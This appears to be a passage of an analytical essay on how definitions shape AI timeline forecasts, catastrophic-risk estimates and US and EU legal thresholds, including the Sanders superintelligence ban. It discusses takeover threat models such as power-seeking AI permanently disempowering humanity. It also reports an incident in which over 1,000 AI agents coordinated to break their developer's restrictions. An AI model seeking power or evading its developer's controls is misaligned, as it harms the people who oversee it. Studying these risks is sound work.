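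### Separating wording from disagreement

The raw answers to the 2023 survey allow comparisons that change one thing at a time. They differ a little from the published dates because Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table uses the medians that Adamczewski reports. Its last row gives the answers at the 15th and 85th percentiles, which enclose the middle 70 per cent of respondents.

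| What changes | What stays the same | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: HLMI to FAOL | Format | 20 to 70 | 30% to 2% |
| Format: naming a year to naming a probability | HLMI | 20 to 40 | 50% to 30% |
| Person: early to late forecaster | HLMI and format | 7 to 50 | 75% to 4% |

One researcher might expect an even chance of HLMI within 7 years, while another expects an even chance of FAOL after 200. These are the 15th-percentile answer for HLMI and the 85th-percentile answer for FAOL among respondents asked to name a year. The two researchers seem to be 193 years apart. If the second researcher's HLMI forecast were similarly late relative to other respondents' forecasts, it would be about 50 years. Asking both about HLMI would then reduce the gap by 150 years, to 43. If the second researcher had been asked for probabilities instead of years,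 the question format could also have widened the gap.

In the table, changing the person has a larger effect than changing the format and, for the chance within 20 years, a larger effect than changing the definition. The three rows can't be added or turned into shares of a total. The row for the definition includes the effect of the earlier questions about surgeons and truck drivers. The row for the person includes the effects of careless answers and different interpretations of "every task", so it probably overstates how much researchers disagreed about AI.

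Much of that disagreement is still real. Even when answering the same question, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than those from other regions. Respondents also underestimated how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44 per cent said "not much" and only 10 per cent said "a lot".

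Experts also disagree when a question leaves much less room for interpretation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all the survey's questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

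Changes in one person's forecasts are also useful, because if the forecaster keeps the same definition, new wording can't explain a new date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasts, mostly by named researchers, of when machines will do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Several forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, including Dario Amodei and, at the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch acknowledges that the shared definition is a stretch for some of the forecasters, so the comparison is better evidence of which way each forecaster's date moved than of how far apart the forecasters are.

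The 20-year gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project's respondents (2030) and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2050) is hard to explain by wording. Both milestones exclude physical work. The 2030 forecast was for AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task, while the institute's definition covered only 90 per cent of the tasks in each office occupation. That difference should have made the 2030 forecast the later of the two. The institute also required a commercial product, a limit on cost and agreement by a majority, which could add some years to its forecast, but probably not 20.

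A better explanation is that different people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group with the earlier date to junior AI professionals in the AI safety community, and 90 per cent of them expected HLMI by 2040. The institute recruited a broader panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. If both groups used one definition, their forecasts would be easier to compare but would probably still be many years apart.

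## How definitions change estimates of catastrophic risk

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends mainly on how the forecaster defines the technology, whereas a risk estimate depends on at least three definitions: those of the technology, the bad outcome and the causal route between them. Someone who gives a 10 per cent risk of "AI catastrophe" might mean that a terrorist will use AI to kill a tenth of humanity, or that a superintelligence will seize power and keep it. The forecaster also needs to give a deadline and say whether the estimate assumes that the technology will arrive.

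### Three wordings of one question

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues randomly gave participants one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause of the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
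| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate for the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control over advanced AI was twice as high as the median for one from AI advances in general, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. If people die out because they can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction. But AI advances could also cause it in other ways, such as a war in which generals use AI weapons as intended.

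Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between their means (about 2.7 times its standard error). The 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction, so the wording almost certainly raised the answers.

The survey can't show why the estimates differ or which is closer to the truth. Naming a cause may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be *if* people couldn't control AI. The mean rose by only a fifth, and the doubled median probably exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift can move the median from 5% to 10%.

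Nearly all participants also answered a question that assumed high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. They divided 100 per cent among its possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the extremely bad outcome was only 9 per cent, even though the question assumed HLMI and defined that outcome broadly. Having to divide the probability among good and bad outcomes may have lowered the figure.

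In 2023, Ezra Karger's team found a far larger effect of question format, which Grace and colleagues cite as an extreme example. American college graduates surveyed by the team gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the team showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

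The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The examples may have lowered the answers, but the percentage format may also have raised the earlier ones, since people who think an event almost impossible may still write "1 per cent". In another American survey, Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. A list of unlikely events might lower researchers' estimates much less, since those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures in the 2023 survey.

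### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks a risk estimate into parts, which makes it possible to change one definition at a time. The technology is an "APS system", which has three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
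- *Agentic planning*: it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model is good enough to show what it would gain from having power over people.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it chooses its words to promote some objective. An APS system can consist of many smaller systems, and it doesn't have to be AGI or a superintelligence.

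Carlsmith considers an existential catastrophe caused by an AI system seeking power in ways its designers did not intend. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have.

The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. It also gives the figures that a group of superforecasters reached by May 2023, which Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Each running product is the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

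| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10% |
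| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent without changing his definition of the risk. He also warns that the figure is unstable, since it ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he used low or high values for every premise.

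### Changing one definition at a time

An analyst might define the technology by advanced capability alone, dropping planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith's probability for premise 2 would then rise from 80 to nearly 100 per cent, because his doubts about it are mostly about whether those two properties are useful, and he assumes strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general. If nothing else changed, his final risk estimate would be 6.4 per cent.

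But the other premises would also have to change, because a system without objectives doesn't seek power. To count its dangers, the analyst would also need to include other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to design a pathogen. Suppose, for illustration, that these routes have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if advanced AI becomes feasible and power-seeking doesn't cause one. The total risk is then 5.1 + 0.05 × (65 − 5.1), or about 8 per cent. Most of the increase comes from including more routes rather than from broadening the definition of the technology.

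Changing the outcome being forecast can change the risk estimate much more. The estimated risk is 13.5 per cent for a trillion dollars of damage and 5.4 per cent for permanent disempowerment. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far from the end of civilization. Yet a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute lists the 13.5 per cent estimate, rounded to 14, beside forecasts that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

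Premise 6 is unusual because people who expect the same events can still disagree about it. Carlsmith considers it largely a matter of ethics. Someone might think, for example, that AI systems which took power would create a good future. If Carlsmith had used the superforecasters' 40 per cent for this premise, his total would have fallen from 5.1 to 2.2 per cent without any change in what he expected AI to do. In the researcher survey, the premise would be true by definition, because the question counted permanent and severe disempowerment as part of the outcome.

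The superforecasters and Carlsmith also disagree about what would happen. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three premises but much more confident that people would contain the damage. The two running products for disempowerment differ tenfold, so the ethical disagreement over premise 6 explains only part of the gap.

### Objections to multiplying premises

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but people may estimate them poorly. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. By premise 5, for instance, AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and earlier warnings have failed to prevent it. A forecaster who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a probability.

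Another objection, raised by Nate Soares, is that people may avoid very high probabilities. If someone is 95 per cent sure of each of six premises but cautiously writes 80 per cent, the product falls from 74 to 26 per cent. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that the list of premises encourages readers to ask whether one particular system will take over, when safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that takes over.

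The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, since someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. This addition covers only other kinds of power-seeking and excludes catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI.

Carlsmith replies that a direct estimate has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, which gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 5 per cent again. This is weak support, since he was already used to the longer argument and tried to keep his answers consistent. The superforecasters' answers are a better test, and their probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, while their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1 per cent. Part of this gap may arise because the product of several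 medians need not equal the median of each person's product. Even so, the list of premises seems more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a final number.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and gradual disempowerment

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. It counted the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. Five invented cases show how these outcomes differ from Ord's existential catastrophe and from Carlsmith's argument:

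| Case | Tournament's catastrophe | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Carlsmith's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to design a virus that soon kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A war started by faulty AI kills 2 billion people, and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI systems seize power and keep everyone alive but permanently powerless | No | No | Yes, on most views | Yes |
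| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule forever | No | No | Yes, if the regime is bad enough | No |
| Governments and companies gradually stop needing people | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, if people permanently lose influence | No |

Ord's outcome covers the most routes but is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what humanity's "potential" means. If it means the best future still open, the dictator may not have destroyed it, since the regime could in principle choose to free everyone. If it means the expected value of the future, then, as Carlsmith notes, astronomers could cause an existential catastrophe by discovering that the universe is smaller than they thought. A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* similarly argues that questions about whether the future will fall short of its maximum potential call for especially high probabilities, because people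 are unlikely to arrange things perfectly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the last case in the table, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. AI could weaken both. In the United States about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gives companies a reason to provide what they want. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can then use their wealth to influence law and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

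This process requires no sudden jump in capability and no AI that plots to take power, and it could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but no longer influence where the economy is going, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Only the absolute kind directly threatens survival, so a forecaster who considers the relative kind likely could estimate a high risk of existential catastrophe and a very low risk of extinction.

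Gradual loss of control is also difficult to date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as involving many agents and no single defining event. People might lose the ability to reverse it in 2060 but not notice until 2110, so a forecasting question with a deadline of 2100 would need a rule for which date counts.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. Carlsmith cites the limits on nuclear power and human cloning as precedents. Jedlička adds that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to overcome it. Jedlička gives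 good reason to doubt a smooth decline, though cheap labour would probably be harder to give up than cloning. The objection concerns how likely the route is and does not justify leaving it out of a risk estimate.

### Risk if AGI arrives, and risk overall

The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking of dangers. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 4 per cent for nuclear weapons. For extinction, the figures were 0.38 per cent for AI and 0.074 per cent for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters therefore rated nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The AI experts' medians for AI were higher, at 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction.

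All these figures allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives. If *E* is extinction caused by AI and *A* is the arrival of AGI by some date, then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* | *A*) · *P*(*A*) + *P*(*E* | not *A*) · *P*(not *A*).

A survey after the tournament makes it possible to fill in part of this equation. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13 per cent chance by 2070, according to Hadshar's companion post on timelines, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by then. Multiplying these gives 0.13 per cent. The same group's overall estimate was 0.225 per cent, so the remaining 0.095 points must come from AGI after 2070 or from AI that falls short of AGI. (These are medians from separate questions, so the sum is only approximate.)

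If this kind of AGI arrived tomorrow, the typical superforecaster's risk estimate would rise more than fourfold, even without any new evidence that AGI is dangerous. Comparing one person's conditional estimate with another's overall estimate may therefore make a disagreement about timing look like one about danger.

The survey also defined transformative AI, as AI progress in which world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 per cent. The estimates of extinction risk under the different conditions show how much disagreement remains when both groups answer the same question:

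| Chance that AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates from nine to six, which suggests that different timelines explain only part of the gap. Allowing another century for extinction to occur reduces the ratio to little more than two. The groups seem to disagree more about how quickly AGI would cause extinction than about whether it eventually could. Only about 23 AI experts answered these questions, so the exact ratios mean little.

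### Disagreement under shared definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive test. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, chosen because they disagreed, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But at the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, while the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

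The two groups' medians were much closer for a broader set of outcomes, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being, over the next thousand years. The worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Because the question changed both the outcome and the deadline, it is unclear how much each change narrowed the gap. But the deadline was probably important, because the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

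Better definitions would not remove that 405-year difference. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly trace disagreement over whether AGI will transform society at all to beliefs about history and technological change more than to technical knowledge.

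*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although one participant later complained that their group had barely argued. The forecasters' accuracy so far doesn't show which side to believe either. Two Forecasting Research Institute reports cover this. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

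*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such numbers, because extinction caused by AI is too unlike past events for forecasters to use historical frequencies, and no theory exists from which they could calculate the odds. This is a strong argument against a law that takes effect when the estimated risk passes 5 per cent, since a change of wording could determine whether the law applied, but a weaker one against asking two groups the same question to find out where they differ.

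People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. After the tournament, participants decided how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave the largest share to AI.

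## Definitions in law: computing power, generality and superintelligence

Officials who enforce a law have to decide whether it applies to a particular model, and they can't do that from an estimate of extinction risk or the word "AGI". The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and California therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. In September 2026, by contrast, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would ban "artificial superintelligence" itself, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, so criminal courts might have to decide what the term covers.

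### Why laws count operations

A law about AGI would need a test that both companies and officials accept. The Institute for Law & AI notes that exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, may not measure generality in machines, and that some scoring methods make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. The same test results put GPT-5 at either 57 or about 24 per cent of AGI, and a company facing a fine could reasonably argue for the lower figure.

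Such tests also come late, because a developer can run them only on a model that already exists. Training compute can be calculated in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Suppose a company has 16,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that run at 40 per cent of that speed in practice. A training run on them will pass 10²⁵ operations after 18 days and 10²⁶ after about six months. An inspector with the company's records can repeat the calculation.

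Generality may also be the wrong target for laws. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the law should focus on a system's effects and its dangerous capabilities, which can appear in systems that aren't general. A committee paper from the California State Assembly distinguishes "frontier models" from automated decision systems, which are fairly simple tools that make predictions in areas such as hiring, health care and criminal justice. A decision system can repeat the discrimination in its historical data even if it is far from AGI, so it needs a different law from frontier models.

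The institute still considers "AGI" useful in public debate, because companies have announced that they are building it and voters can use the term to ask whether they should. For legal purposes, the institute prefers "general-purpose AI" or "foundation model", because such systems already exist and neither term sets an upper limit on capability.

### The thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

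California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. The strictest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

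The lower of the two levels in the EU's AI Act covers any "general-purpose AI model", defined as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is about as vague as most definitions of AGI, although it leaves out the comparison with people. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Generality still matters, so a model that passes 10²³ but only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the figure can be.

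The Act's upper level covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission presumes that a model belongs in this level if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later.

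Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how the thresholds divide models. It has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well under half of California's. Two US Senate bills, one from Bernie Sanders and one from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, use the same two figures.

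| Rule | Threshold | Does it cover Llama 3.1 405B? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | 10²³, plus generality | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes, by presumption |
| Sanders bill, pause on advanced AI | 10²⁵ | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | No |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | No |

The same Llama model would fall outside California's frontier law but would have to undergo safety testing in Europe, with a deadline of August 2027 because Meta released it before the rules applied. The treatment differs because California set its computing-power threshold ten times higher, not because the two laws reflect different views of what Llama can do.

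### What the count misses

The most serious objection to thresholds based on computing power is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same abilities with less computation. Genewein and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both the Californian and European thresholds.

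Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. By the same estimates, better hardware and greater investment together multiply the operations a leading company can afford by 3.75 a year, so a company at 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ in about 21 months. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer exceptional and misses more small models that can do what once worried lawmakers. American officials had the first problem in the 1990s, when they had to keep raising the export threshold for computers.

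Computation after training can matter as much as computation during it. The software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles to almost 100 per cent added nothing to its training compute. A company can also run a model for longer on each question, or run a thousand copies and keep the best answer, without getting closer to a legal threshold for training compute.

Companies could also game a threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or by using a large model to write the training text for a small one. The AI Act addresses the second method by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If training a small model takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations and writing its training text took another 4 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the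 duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than most customers would ever use.

These are good reasons not to treat training compute as a measure of danger, but it can still be a useful first filter if it is used only to select models that officials should examine more closely. A compute threshold exempts most small companies, since few can afford 10²⁵ operations. It also applies before a model exists and leaves companies little room for argument. The European system uses its threshold this way, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

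How accurate a threshold has to be depends on what happens to the models it selects. Wrongly including a harmless model does fairly little damage if the law requires a safety test and a report, but far more if the law halts the model's development.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Institute for Law & AI cites research showing that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often compare it with human performance. The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar uses both approaches. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would pause work on advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. The bill's official summary defines these systems by the 10²⁵ threshold. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence,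 and that ban relies on a comparison with people.

Descriptions of the Sanders-Casar bill have differed in how they compare superintelligence with human ability. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release issued the same day, Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence". Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, the Associated Press described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take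 a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Stan's paraphrase of the bill's text more specifically describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

A system exactly as good as people at everything would be AGI by most definitions. The summary's wording covers such a system, but the press release's doesn't. Bostrom's superintelligence, which must greatly exceed humans, is much further off than either. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says superintelligence generally means AI that surpasses even AGI. That same week, President Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

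A statutory definition overrides such habits of speech, but it still has to settle which people count as "human". The models of late 2026 give different results depending on the answer:

| Wording | Compared with typical adults | Compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: match or exceed, across a broad range | Almost certainly covered | Arguable |
| Bill, as Stan paraphrases it: beat, in most domains or tasks | Arguable | Not covered |

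The best models write, translate, program and do mathematics at least as well as a typical adult, which is surely a broad range of tasks. Matching professionals is harder. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which falls short of "most" even though the score counts ties as well as wins, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The choice of comparison group therefore matters about as much as the change from "match" to "exceed", but none of the published wordings specifies the group.

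The summary's phrase "domains or tasks" could also cover systems that few people would call superintelligences. A program that plays fifty board games better than any champion, for example, beats people at a broad range of tasks, all within one domain.

Both the summary and the bill have an alternative definition that doesn't depend on generality. It covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the summary includes "undermining the U.S. government" as one way of doing so. A system that could attack power grids and military networks might qualify even if it could do nothing else. This definition fits the sponsors' worry better than a comparison with human intelligence does, but "undermining" could cover anything from a coup to a disinformation campaign.

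### Does the ban cover existing AI?

The broadest part of the bill is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". In a November 2026 critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the listed traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

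Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill's sponsors provided evidence for this in their September press release announcing it, where they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions closely match traits listed in the bill. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

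The research trait leaves some room for argument. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating, but argues that "automate" needs no qualifier. Yet automating research could mean doing some of its steps or the whole process, and existing models do many steps but not the whole. Researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey saw a similar difference between automating every task and automating every occupation. American courts often resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a judge might well choose the narrower reading of "automate".

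The trait of deceiving humans is harder to limit. Any competent language model can write a convincing lie when asked. If "capacity" includes what a model does on request, the ban would cover most chatbots, including small ones that run on laptops. If it includes only deception that the user didn't ask for, the ban would be much narrower, but enforcing it would require tests of whether a model deceives people unprompted.

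Casar responds to concerns about the bill's breadth by saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that AI could bring medical breakthroughs. The bill would indeed spare a program that only reads X-rays, but this doesn't address concerns about the leading general models. The September summary suggests a better reply, since it says the new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". A developer might then be able to keep a model after removing a forbidden trait. But nobody can yet reliably remove an ability such as deception from a language model, and according to Schlangen, the ban applies to any system that displays the trait.

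Supporters could also accept the charge and argue that existing AI is dangerous enough to ban. The sponsors' first press release cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Fortune reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

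This is a serious case for strict regulation, but it makes the bill's title misleading. "Superintelligence" suggests a machine that doesn't exist yet. A voter might support banning such a machine without wanting to ban the program that helps with their tax return, and a poll about banning superintelligence wouldn't distinguish the two. If Congress wants to stop present-day models from hacking computers or helping to design weapons, it could forbid those abilities directly without using the word "superintelligence".

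### A statement, an inspection bill and a narrower ban

The word is less of a problem in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a far higher bar than the Sanders bill's. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this wording. The signatories of the statement include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

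The Statement doesn't specify who measures the scientific consensus, or how a regulator could recognize that a project is heading for superintelligence before it gets there. This is acceptable for a petition, because signatories only have to agree on a direction. A ban with criminal penalties has to be much more exact, because courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

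Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, avoids this difficulty by making superintelligence something for officials to study. The developer of a system above the compute threshold would have to give the Department of Energy information about it and take part in testing. Deploying a system without complying would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill text on congress.wiki. The tests would look for dangers such as loss of control, and the department would also have to assess "the potential for controlled AI systems to reach artificial superintelligence" (quoted in Reason, 2025). The department would then give Congress recommendations, which could include nationalization.

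A poor definition of superintelligence would do less damage in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill than in the Sanders bill. If the department used too broad a definition, it would write an alarming report, and Congress could disagree. Under the Sanders bill, the same mistake could make a product illegal. But a small, efficient model could escape inspection entirely under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action on that bill after its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

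Some lawmakers now prefer to target recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna planned a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Casar also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thinks it could attract Republican votes. Schlangen found that the Sanders bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

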